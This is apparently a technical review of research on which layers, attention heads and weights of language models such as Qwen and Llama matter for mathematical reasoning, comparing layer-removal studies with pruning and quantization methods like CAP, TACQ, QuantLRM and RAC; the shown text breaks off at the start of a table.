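In Qwen, removing layer 23 lowered accuracy in mathematics the most, and removing neighbouring layers lowered it somewhat less. In Llama, the critical layers were mostly 15 and 18. The numbering starts at 0, so these are the 24th of Qwen's 28 layers and the 16th and 19th of Llama's 32. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60 to 80%, while the worst single removal for factual recall lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30%. The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, at all five difficulty levels of the MATH problems and in all seven subject categories. Drops this large on hundreds of problems cannot be due to chance, though many of the differences on AIME could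 be.

Removing one of the first layers left both families unable to write coherent text. Nepal and colleagues connect this to earlier work on single weights whose removal breaks a model. Some of the Llama models were also vulnerable to the removal of a final layer.

The Qwen comparison is flawed because, according to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek trained the Qwen student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, rather than from the general Qwen-2.5-7B. The Llama student was trained from the base it is compared with, so that pair is the better test of whether distillation moves the critical layers.

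### Fluent text, wrong sums

One of the GSM8K-style questions in the study asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The intact base Qwen model answered correctly. Without layer 23, the model set out the same steps in equally fluent English but got the arithmetic wrong.

| Step | Intact | Without layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per minute, 8 ÷ 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
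| Minutes needed, 120 ÷ 0.4 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Hours needed | 5 | 30 |

The last step is also miscalculated, since 2,400 minutes is 40 hours. The base Llama model without layer 15 made similar errors, calculating 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and later 480 ÷ 60 as 96. In both cases, the model still planned the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong.

These examples suggest a simpler explanation for the gap between mathematics and factual recall. A trivia answer takes a few words, while a mathematics answer requires a chain of correct steps. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, accuracy on a one-step task falls by 9 points, but accuracy on a ten-step task falls by about 55 points, from 90% to 35%. A layer could therefore look critical for mathematics just because the answers are longer.

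*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, rules out the build-up of errors as the whole explanation. It gave models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors had no chance to build up. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, and the layers whose removal hurt accuracy corresponded to those that mattered on GSM8K.

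The follow-up also measured how repetitive the text became. In Llama and Qwen, the writing stayed largely intact near the sharpest drops in accuracy. Removing layer 24 from a Mistral model did not reduce accuracy, but the model rambled on after giving a valid answer. Ordinary summarising was barely affected unless a removal damaged writing in general. Removing a critical layer therefore does not harm all tasks alike.

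The critical layers also matter outside mathematics. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a sharp rise in unbalanced parentheses when the model wrote code. Arithmetic and matching brackets both require exact handling of symbols, but neither needs much reasoning in the usual sense, so "critical for calculation and syntax" fits the evidence better than "critical for reasoning".

### Inside the critical layers

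Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both blocks contributed to the drop. At Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had little effect.

Removing a layer's attention has the same effect as setting its output projection to zero, so this experiment also bears on Shao and Wu's hypothesis that the output projection matters most for reasoning. It gives the hypothesis some support at layer 15 and none at layer 18. However, their hypothesis is about reasoning models, and this part of the study did not include any.

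To explore why these layers might matter, Nepal and colleagues looked at how the model groups tokens. They ran one long prompt containing 14 mathematics problems with solutions through each model. At every layer, they sorted the tokens into clusters with similar activations and compared the result with the clusters at the first layer. Their measure is normalised mutual information:

NMI = I(C, D) / ( ½ [H(C) + H(D)] )

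C and D are the two sets of clusters. H measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the clusters in one set, and I measures how well a token's cluster in one set predicts its cluster in the other. The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The score fell sharply in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. It stayed roughly flat on a prompt of 20 trivia questions. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers mix different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators, which the first layer keeps apart.

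They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it is only weak evidence. It uses one prompt per task, and the trivia prompt has less varied tokens, which could explain the flat line. It also involves no intervention, so the clusters may change in these layers for reasons unrelated to solving the problems.

### Why the two maps can differ

Zhang and colleagues scored the same Llama student and base model and found that the final layer stood out in the student but mostly not in the base model. Nepal and colleagues found layers 15 and 18 critical in both. These findings are compatible because the two groups asked different questions.

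Nepal and colleagues counted correct answers, and one wrong multiplication is enough to make an answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimated how sensitive the loss is on passages showing their four reasoning behaviours, which don't include calculation. A layer that the model needs to divide 120 by 0.4 may have little influence on whether it writes "wait", and the final layer may strongly affect the probability of "wait" but contribute little to the division.

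This would also explain why only one of the maps changed. Every version of a model has to calculate, so a layer needed for arithmetic should look critical before and after any kind of training. The base model rarely backtracks, but distillation taught the student to do it often, so a measure based on backtracking is much more likely to change.

For the same reason, the evidence does not support the broader claim by Nepal and colleagues that "post-training does not create new reasoning layers". They showed that the old layers remain necessary, but did not test whether other layers had become necessary for behaviours that the base model lacked. The changed gradient map also does not show that distillation moved the calculation to the final layer.

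The two methods could disagree even about the same outcome, because gradient estimates are unreliable for a change as large as removing a layer.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* shows how much a layer's apparent importance depends on the way the model is tested. When Llama-3.1-8B was scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When it had to write out answers to questions from the same benchmark, middle and deep layers mattered too.

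### An experiment that could decide

The most useful test would apply both measures to the Llama pair. Researchers would remove one layer at a time from the base model and the student, and record accuracy, the amount of backtracking and the loss on plain narrative text after each removal. They would also compute gradient scores for both models on the same traces.

The two models start from very different accuracies, so they should be compared by the share of accuracy each one keeps. Suppose the base model solves 45 problems out of 100 and the student solves 90. If removing the final layer leaves them with 36 and 45, the base model has kept 80% of its accuracy and the student only 50%. That would be good evidence that distillation made the final layer more important for solving problems, provided the student's narrative text did not also suffer more than the base model's. If both kept about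 the same share but the student lost most of its backtracking, the final layer would matter for backtracking but not for the answer.

Part of this experiment has already been done. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports the accuracy of both Llama models on GSM8K when each layer is removed on its own. In both models, the largest drops, of 60 points or more, came from removing early and middle layers. Removing deeper layers hurt the student slightly less than the base model. This favours Nepal and colleagues' account, because a student that had come to rely on its final layer to solve problems should be more vulnerable to losing it. But GSM8K is easy for the student, which may be able to solve most of it without backtracking.

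However, a final layer can be critical. The same paper identifies layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last) as especially important on GSM8K in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 36 layers. For some attention heads in layer 35, removing that head alone lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The researchers did not test the base version of Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether reasoning training made that layer critical.

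### Late layers in a visual model

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the same method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text. It skipped each of the model's 28 layers in turn on text-only problems from GSM8K and MATH500, and found that reasoning depended mainly on the last third, layers 19 to 27. That range includes layer 23, the critical layer in the text-only Qwen models.

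The agreement is encouraging but imprecise. Li and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, which is too short for many worked solutions. A layer could look important because removing it made the model wordier, so its answer no longer fit within the limit. They also caution that a sensitive layer is necessary for the task but may not be sufficient.

They then asked where reinforcement learning improves such models. They took three publicly available training recipes, each with a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, and built hybrids from the two stages by copying whole thirds of the network. They conclude that the improvements lie consistently in the middle and late thirds. The scores on text-only mathematics are much less consistent:

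| Training recipe | Supervised stage | Middle and late thirds from RL | Early third from RL | Full RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 78 | 81 | 73 | 78 |
| MMR1 | 60 | 61 | 79 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 81 | 85 | 85 | 88 |

In the MMR1 model, copying only the early third of the layers raised the score by 19 points, while copying the other two thirds raised it by one point. In ReVisual-R1, both ways of copying gave the same score.

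Li and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen. The model's score on their measure of text-only reasoning rose from 26 to 34 both with ordinary training and with the late third frozen, although they describe changes to the later layers as necessary for the gains. With the middle third frozen, the score reached 38. Freezing the late third slightly lowered the score for combining visual information with reasoning, from 29 to 27.

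So a model may need its late layers to do mathematics even if training did not have to change them. This is another reason that the stable critical layers Nepal and colleagues found cannot show where reasoning training changed the model.

### Removing several layers at once

Engineers who prune for speed usually remove several layers, then retrain the model to recover some of the lost performance. *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao et al., 2026) compared this method, called depth pruning, with width pruning, which keeps every layer but makes it narrower. The study used two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on long reasoning traces. Each model was calibrated and retrained on text from its original training data. The table shows the average relative loss in score after retraining.

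| Weights removed | Pruning | Instruction model, classification | Instruction model, generation | Reasoning model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Depth | 10.2% | 22.9% | 43.6% |
| | Width | 13.1% | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| 40% | Depth | 24.9% | 55.6% | 85.4% |
| | Width | 30.6% | 41.8% | 77.7% |

The reasoning model lost more than 42% of its score with every depth-pruning method at the 20% level, which removes about six layers. Ding and colleagues gave the reasoning and instruction models different tests, and the reasoning model's included AIME and other hard problems. The tests could account for the entire difference between the two models, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models are more fragile.

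They also conclude that depth matters more than width when pruning is heavy. For reasoning, this conclusion depends on one width-pruning method, SliceGPT. At 40% pruning, the average score fell from 35.7 to 11.3 with SliceGPT and to 4.7 with the other width method. Most of the depth methods did about as badly as the latter, with scores between 3.3 and 8.5. At 20%, depth pruning did less harm than width pruning.

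The depth method ShortGPT removes the layers that change the residual stream least, as measured by the similarity between each layer's input and output. It selected the same six layers, 23 to 28, in both models, and ranked most of the others in nearly the same order. This may be further evidence that reasoning training leaves layer importance unchanged, but the measure may simply be insensitive to reasoning, since the ranking also hardly changed when Ding and colleagues calibrated it on Wikipedia text. The final layer was not among the 19 lowest-ranked layers in either model, which suggests that it does unusual work whether or not a model has been trained to reason.

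ShortGPT left Llama's critical layers 15 and 18 in place, yet the reasoning model's average score fell from 35.7 to 20.3. Single-layer tests are therefore a poor predictor of which groups of layers can be removed together. This may be because some layers can substitute for one another. Shrestha and colleagues similarly call single-layer tests "diagnostic rather than predictive".

Retraining can restore some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a quarter of a model's layers cut accuracy on one-token arithmetic from 72.5% to 29% on average, and that fine-tuning on the original model's answers raised it to 51.1%. In a more favourable test, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on answers to GSM8K's own training problems. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2% in a pruned Qwen model, which had scored 89.4% before pruning, and from 0.9% to 51.5% in a pruned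 Llama model, which had scored 79.3%. The remaining layers had evidently kept, or could relearn, much of what the task requires, so even a near-total collapse after pruning does not show that the ability could reside only in the missing layers.

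## Using importance scores to choose which weights to protect

If a score finds the weights that reasoning depends on, protecting those weights during compression should give a better model than protecting others. Three recent methods try this with different scores: how much the loss rises when an attention head is missing, how much harm rounding a weight is expected to do, and how much a weight changed during reasoning training. A fourth method changes only the calibration data, so it shows how much improvement is possible without identifying the weights that reasoning depends on.

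### Masking attention heads

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, propose a method called Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP). They calibrate it on GSM8K, on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts) and on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), with 128 to 256 problems from each. They set the output of one attention head h to zero and measure the average rise in loss on the target text:

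Δ(h) = average of [ L(model without h) − L(intact model) ]

A few problems can produce very large rises, so they split the problems into three or five groups and take the median of the groups' results. They then convert each head's result to a factor between 1 and 10, and multiply the size of every weight by the factor of the head it belongs to:

I(h) = 1 + 9 · (Δ(h) − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min)

S_ij = |W_ij| · I(h)

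CAP deletes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model until it reaches the target sparsity. Its scoring formula has the same form as Wanda's, but uses the head's factor instead of the size of the input.

Suppose a model has three heads, and masking them raises the loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.9. CAP gives them factors of 1, 2 and 10. A weight of 0.02 in the third head scores 0.20, while a weight of 0.15 in the first scores 0.15, so CAP deletes the larger weight first. If masking the third head raised the loss by 9 instead, the second head's factor would drop from 2 to 1.1. One extreme head can therefore give nearly all the others similar factors.

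MLP blocks have no heads, so CAP gives every MLP weight the average factor of the attention heads in its layer. This is a crude substitute for scoring the MLPs themselves, which hold about 81% of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers. It assumes that a layer with important attention heads also has an important MLP. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sheth and colleagues found the most important heads in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the network, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero. CAP therefore gives little protection to the MLP in layer 18. Yet Nepal and colleagues found that removing this MLP from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct damaged mathematics performance about as much as removing the whole layer.

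| Model | Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | None | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| | 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.4 |
| | | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.4 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.7 |
| | | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.6 |
| | 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| | | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |
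| Mistral-7B | 0% | None | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.2 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| | | CAP | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| | 50% | Wanda | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 |
| | | CAP | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 10.5 |

CAP's best result is on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity, where Llama-3 scored 70.8 when pruned with CAP and 43.9 when pruned with Wanda. But on GSM8K at the same sparsity, the CAP-pruned model scored 6.7 points lower than the Wanda-pruned one.

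Some of these scores probably reflect formatting as much as reasoning, because Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if the last line had the required form. Wanda's GSM8K score rose by 12.6 points when sparsity increased from 10% to 20%, and both methods scored higher on ARC-Challenge with Mistral at 50% sparsity than at 20%, although deleting more weights should not make a model reason better. Guessing would score about 50% on StrategyQA and 25% on ARC-Challenge, so the models that scored 6.9 and 8.5 mostly failed to give a readable answer. Sheth and colleagues suggest that formatting errors explain why CAP trailed on GSM8K at 20% sparsity. The same errors could explain its lead on ARC-Challenge.

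They attribute the collapse of Llama-3 at 50% sparsity to the treatment of MLP weights. This is plausible, because attention holds only about 19% of the weights, so most of the deletions have to come from the MLP modules. But CAP treats Mistral's MLP weights the same way, and it did better than Wanda on all three tests of Mistral at 50%. Mistral's head scores are more even, which would make the layer averages more alike and so less harmful when wrong.

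CAP also assumes that one set of scores can serve several kinds of reasoning. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rounded one layer of Llama-3-8B at a time to 3 bits and ranked the layers by how much this harmed perplexity, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge results. The GSM8K and perplexity rankings had almost no correlation (−0.08, where 1 means identical order), which suggests that a score based on ordinary text would protect the wrong layers for mathematics. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge rankings also hardly agreed (0.20). In Qwen2.5-7B, the ARC-Challenge ranking was closer to the one for perplexity (0.38) than to the one for GSM8K (0.08). Measurement noise could lower all of these correlations, but they give little support to the idea that protecting one set of layers would preserve reasoning in general.

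The choice of target text also matters. Mishra (2026) found in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* that scoring heads on the wrong tokens could lower accuracy after pruning by about 30 points.

### Predicting the damage from rounding

Masking a head measures the harm from losing it entirely. Quantization does something milder, since it only moves each weight to a nearby value that the format can store. An important weight that already lies close to such a value needs no protection. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, account for this in a method called TACQ. They first quantize the whole model in the ordinary way to see what value Q(W) each weight W would take. The first-order Taylor estimate then predicts the change in loss from rounding that weight alone:

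L(Q(W)) − L(W) ≈ L′(W) · (Q(W) − W)

The usual importance estimate, |W · L′(W)|, predicts the damage from deleting a weight, which is the right question for pruning but not for quantization. The two can rank weights in opposite orders. In this example, the format can store multiples of 0.2:

| Weight | Gradient | Rounded value | Predicted damage if deleted | Predicted damage if rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
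| 0.61 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The first weight is almost three times as important by the usual estimate, but rounding the second should do about five times as much harm. An engineer who can protect only one of them should choose the second.

TACQ's final score multiplies the predicted damage by the size of the weight:

S = |W| · |L′(W)| · |Q(W) − W|

Xiao and colleagues multiply by |W| because Q(W) is only an estimate. GPTQ, which does the actual quantizing, adjusts weights as it goes, so a weight predicted to change little may change more. The extra factor favours large weights to allow for this. However, a weight whose predicted change is exactly zero still scores zero, and the score is no longer a prediction of the loss.

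TACQ keeps the top-scoring weights, about 0.35% of the total, in 16 bits. To test the score, Xiao and colleagues changed only how they chose these weights. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. The model scored 66.5 before quantization.

| Score used to choose the protected weights | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
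| Size of the weight | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient, with signs allowed to cancel | 34.2 | 61.7 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Predicted damage if deleted | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Predicted damage if rounded | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| TACQ's product of all three | 49.2 | 63.9 |

The choice of weights clearly matters at 2 bits, where choosing them by TACQ's score did 16 points better than choosing them by size. The table also shows that letting positive and negative gradients cancel gives worse results. The formula for scoring reasoning behaviours has the same weakness.

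The prediction for rounding did no better than the prediction for deletion, although in theory it is closer to the damage that quantization does. This is probably because most weights are close to zero, which the format can store. When a weight rounds to zero, rounding deletes it, so the two scores are identical. The advantage of the full product is also small. At 3 bits it is 0.6 points, and TACQ's own 3-bit score on this test differs by the same amount between two tables in the paper.

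TACQ's advantage over other methods was largest at 2 bits. It scored 36.1 on GSM8K, compared with 20.1 for SliM-LLM, the strongest competitor, and 2.9 for plain GPTQ. The unquantized model scored 73.5. On a test of writing database queries, TACQ scored 21.9 and SliM-LLM scored zero. At 3 bits, TACQ's lead over SliM-LLM on GSM8K shrank to 0.8 points (67.1 compared with 66.2), which is within the variation between runs.

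CAP and TACQ can be compared on GSM8K because both studies used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CAP kept 82% of the model's original score after deleting a fifth of the weights. TACQ kept 91% while reducing the weights to about a fifth of their original size. This is a strong practical argument for TACQ, although most of the difference in size comes from rounding the weights, not from choosing which ones to protect.

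Xiao and colleagues also found that, at 3 bits, the choice of calibration data changed the score by more than any gain from protecting weights. With plain GPTQ, which protects no weights, the 3-bit model scored 17.5 on GSM8K when calibrated on ordinary web text and 52.0 when calibrated on worked GSM8K problems. Protecting the chosen weights then added another 15 points. At 4 bits, the choice of calibration data changed the score by only 2.4 points.

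### Protecting the weights that moved most and least

CAP and TACQ both need sample text to compute their scores. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2026), in *QuantLRM*, take theirs from the model's training history instead. Several of them also worked on the importance-shift maps, but this method uses neither those maps nor tagged passages. It compares each weight before and after reasoning training:

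Δ = |W_after − W_before|

The obvious approach would be to protect the weights that moved furthest. Zhang and colleagues propose protecting both ends of the range, on the grounds that the largest moves carry what training taught the model, while weights that hardly moved may be important for general abilities such as language. They turn each move into a score with two halves of a quadratic curve that meet at the median move m:

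f(Δ) = 1 + 9 · ( (m − Δ) / (m − Δ_min) )², for moves up to m

f(Δ) = 1 + 9 · ( (Δ − m) / (Δ_max − m) )², for moves above m

The median move scores 1, and the smallest and largest both score 10. Suppose the smallest move is 1, the median 3 and the largest 11. Moves of 2 and 7 are each halfway between the median and an end, so both score 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The score needs a separate curve on each side of the median because most moves are small, and a single curve centred on the middle of the range would place nearly all of them at the low end.

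Weights that did not move at all are a special case. They receive f = 1 and do not count towards the median or the minimum. Instead, the method multiplies the average score of each input channel by the number of unmoved weights in it, Z, plus one:

I = (average of f over the channel) · (Z + 1)

This count can easily affect the score more than the curve does. Unmoved weights can exceed 1% of the total, so a channel of 4,096 weights might contain 41 of them. That count would multiply the score by 42, while the average of f can never exceed 10.

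Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by keeping the top-scoring channels in 16 bits and rounding the rest to 3 bits. They protected 5% of the weights in the 32-billion-weight Qwen student and 30% in the 8-billion-weight Llama student. The table shows average accuracy on four tests: 120 AIME problems, FOLIO, Temporal Sequences and GPQA Diamond.

| Channels protected | Qwen-32B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
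| Largest inputs | 68.5 | 26.4 |
| Largest moves | 63.6 | not tested |
| Middle moves | 65.1 | 26.1 |
| Both ends, without counting unmoved weights | 62.9 | 44.2 |
| Both ends, counting unmoved weights | 70.3 | 43.4 |

In the Qwen student, protecting the weights that moved the most worked less well than protecting those that moved a moderate amount. This is direct evidence against measuring importance for reasoning by how far weights moved, as Shao and Wu did when they singled out the output projection.

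The table gives mixed support for protecting both ends. In the Llama student, the curve alone raised accuracy by about 18 points over protecting the middle, and counting unmoved weights added nothing. In the Qwen student, the curve alone gave the worst result, and the whole benefit came from counting unmoved weights. The formula therefore seems to work for different reasons in the two models.

In their final method, Zhang and colleagues use the scores to decide how much to scale up each channel before rounding, as AWQ does with input sizes. They raise the scores to a power between 0 and 1 and choose the power that best preserves each module's outputs on calibration text. No weights stay in 16 bits, so the comparison with other 3-bit methods is fair.

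| Model | Average, 16-bit | Average, best earlier 3-bit method | Average, QuantLRM | AIME, best earlier 3-bit method | AIME, QuantLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 44.2 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.2 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 68.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 68.7 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 38.3 |

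QuantLRM had the best average and the best AIME score for all five models, with AIME leads of 4 to 12 problems out of 120. Any one of these leads could be due to chance, but five in the same direction probably are not. The largest gain, 6.6 points, was for a model trained with reinforcement learning. For the 70-billion-weight Llama student at 4 bits, QuantLRM did no better than AWQ, and all the quantized versions scored at least as well as the original.

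These gains are useful to engineers but are little evidence of where reasoning training had its effects. QuantLRM's choice of what to protect depends heavily on weights that training left unchanged, and those weights cannot store anything that training added. The method also works with weight changes from an unrelated round of training. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, which could already reason, trained it further on mathematics solutions, and used the resulting weight changes to quantize it. After about 2,000 training steps, the quantized model began to match or beat the AWQ version.

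### Changing the calibration data instead

*Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC), which changes only the calibration data for existing pruning methods such as SparseGPT. That data is usually web text, but a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own trace. RAC therefore runs the unpruned model on a set of problems, generating up to 8,192 tokens for each, and adds those traces to the calibration data. It still removes the same share of weights from every module.

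The table shows accuracy on MATH500 after SparseGPT removed 50% of the weights using one of three kinds of calibration data, each with a million tokens: web text, mathematics problems without solutions, and the same problems with the model's own traces.

| Model | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
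| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 56.4 | 47.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 1 to 2 points. For the 8-billion-weight Llama student, calibrating with traces recovered 20.6 of the 35.8 points lost to pruning with web text. Restoring the final layer's MLP in the 3-bit version of the same model recovered only about a third of the loss, although the tests and the kind of compression were different. Pruning with traces also led to less rambling output than pruning with web text. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student took 23 minutes to complete the test before pruning, 135 minutes after pruning with web text and 35 minutes after pruning with traces.

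Much of the Llama students' improvement came from using mathematics problems alone. Adding traces raised the 70-billion-weight model's score by only another 1.2 points. The traces can also come from another model. Lucas and colleagues pruned the 7-billion-weight Qwen student using either its own traces or those of the 14-billion-weight student. At 40% sparsity there was no meaningful difference, while at 50% the pruned model scored 90.0 with its own traces and 87.6 with the larger model's.

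Traces help with Wanda as well as SparseGPT. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, they raised Qwen3-8B's score from 81.4 to 87.8 compared with problems alone. CAP has no published results on these models, so it can't be compared directly. Still, Wanda preserved most of Qwen3-8B's mathematical ability, while Llama-3-8B lost nearly all of its ability at the same sparsity in tests by Sheth and colleagues. Their Wanda baseline may therefore have been unusually weak, which would make CAP's gains look larger than they are.

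Later work also finds that reasoning traces make good calibration data for pruning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that a model's own traces gave the best results on every test except AIME, and *OBC-Prune* reports that selecting traces by difficulty and length works better than using all of them. The evidence for quantization is less clear. Zhang and colleagues chose channels by the size of their inputs. In both models they tested, accuracy was slightly lower when they measured those inputs on other models' reasoning traces than when they used AWQ's usual text. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B averaged 68.3 over several tests when calibrated on GSM8K alone, compared with 68.9 when calibrated on an even mixture of GSM8K and Wikipedia text. They argue that narrow data preserves only the directions the task uses. The difference is small, but it suggests that a calibration set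 can be too specialised.

RAC depends on importance scores in that SparseGPT and Wanda both rank individual weights, and new calibration data changes the ranking. But the ranking applies only within a module, and RAC neither uses nor requires an estimate of which layers or modules matter for reasoning.

### From a better model to a location

A protection method's success shows that its score identifies weights whose compression hurts the model's performance, but it does not show that the model stores its reasoning in those weights.

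The weights these scores select may matter for everything the model does. Xiao and colleagues also ran TACQ with ordinary web text in place of a specific task. At 2 bits, it reduced Llama-3-8B's perplexity on such text to 25.2, compared with 136.6 for plain GPTQ. The formula evidently finds weights that are fragile in general, so its success on mathematics problems does not require weights that are special to mathematics. CAP offers somewhat better evidence of an effect specific to reasoning. At 20% sparsity, it left Llama-3 with higher perplexity than Wanda did but better scores on two of the three reasoning tests, which would be expected if it sacrificed general ability to preserve reasoning. It did not do better on GSM8K, the test that depends most on working through several steps.

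The second reason is that protecting other weights might have worked as well. *DRPruning* (2024) reports that repeating its pruning with different random seeds removed noticeably different parts of a model, with no significant difference in perplexity. If several selections of weights lead to equally good models, the success of one selection doesn't show that its weights are the location of an ability.

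This problem has already come up in research on model editing. Researchers often edited the place that a localisation method had picked out, and if the model's behaviour changed as intended, they took this as confirmation of the localisation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that localisation scores were unrelated to how well edits worked. It points out that a successful edit does not show that stronger localisation makes editing more successful, that the chosen place is necessary, or that it is the best one. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. Five of these heads, each edited alone, gave as much control over the model's truthfulness as a larger group did, and none of them looked like the place where the model represents truth.

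The same objections apply to protection, and they can be answered for only some of the methods. TACQ has the best controls, because Xiao and colleagues also protected equal numbers of weights chosen in other ways. Their results show that TACQ's selection is much better than choosing by weight size, but not that it is the only good one. The comparison between CAP and Wanda changes too many things at once. CAP applies one threshold to the whole model, so its scores also determine how many weights each layer loses, whereas Wanda removes the same share of weights from every output. CAP could therefore do better just by deleting fewer weights from sensitive layers, even if its choice of heads within those layers were no better than random.

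*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) describes a control that could separate these explanations. It keeps the number of surviving weights in each layer but shuffles which ones survive. Applying it to CAP would show whether the scores identify important weights or only set a good number of weights to keep in each layer. The original experiment retrained the network after shuffling, but CAP does not retrain, so a fairer version would shuffle the factors among the heads of each layer and then prune as usual.

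Showing that weights matter for reasoning in particular also requires comparing tasks. Weights chosen for reasoning should protect reasoning better than weights chosen for another task, and should protect that other task less well. Xiao and colleagues made part of this comparison with different subjects in MMLU. At 3 bits, TACQ scored 60.2 on humanities questions when calibrated on humanities and 59.9 when calibrated on science and mathematics, so the weights chosen for science and mathematics worked almost as well. At 2 bits the gap widened to 10 points, but the calibration data for GPTQ had also changed, so the choice of protected weights may not be the cause.

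Even a clear difference between tasks would show only that reasoning needs the protected weights. Those weights may pass on information rather than store the behaviour.

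## An audit of reasoning importance in four small models

Methods that protect important weights work as intended only if their scores measure importance for reasoning. Mishra examined three choices in computing such a score: which tokens to measure the loss on, how small a part of the model to score, and whether to subtract that part's importance for other text. Each choice changed which parts looked important.

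### Three sets of tokens

The audit covers R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and two conventional models of the same sizes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pairs match only roughly, because DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models from mathematics versions of Qwen2.5.

Mishra scored each attention head by how much the loss rose without it, as Causal Attribution Pruning does, but replaced the head's output with its average over the calibration data instead of with zero. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it is about 0.001 when p is 99.9% and 1.6 when p is 20%. The audit compares three ways to measure the loss: on the reasoning trace, on the final answer after the trace, and on the final answer with the trace deleted from the input.

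The calibration data were 128 grade-school problems from GSM8K that the model had solved, together with its traces. Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads and tested the model on about 500 other GSM8K problems. Mishra repeated this procedure with five calibration samples for the smaller models and three for the larger ones. Accuracy stayed close to the original as heads were removed, then fell abruptly. The comparisons therefore use the number of removed heads at which pruning by trace scores halves accuracy, which is 40 or 44 of 336 in the smaller models and 118 of 784 in the larger ones.

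### Why the final answer is a poor target

The final answer determines whether the model is right, but scoring it would mostly measure copying, because a trace usually states the answer before the model gives it formally.

| Model | Loss on answer, with trace | Loss on answer, without trace | Top head's share of importance (answer scores) | Points lost by using answer scores instead of trace scores (95% interval) |
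|---|---|---|---|---|
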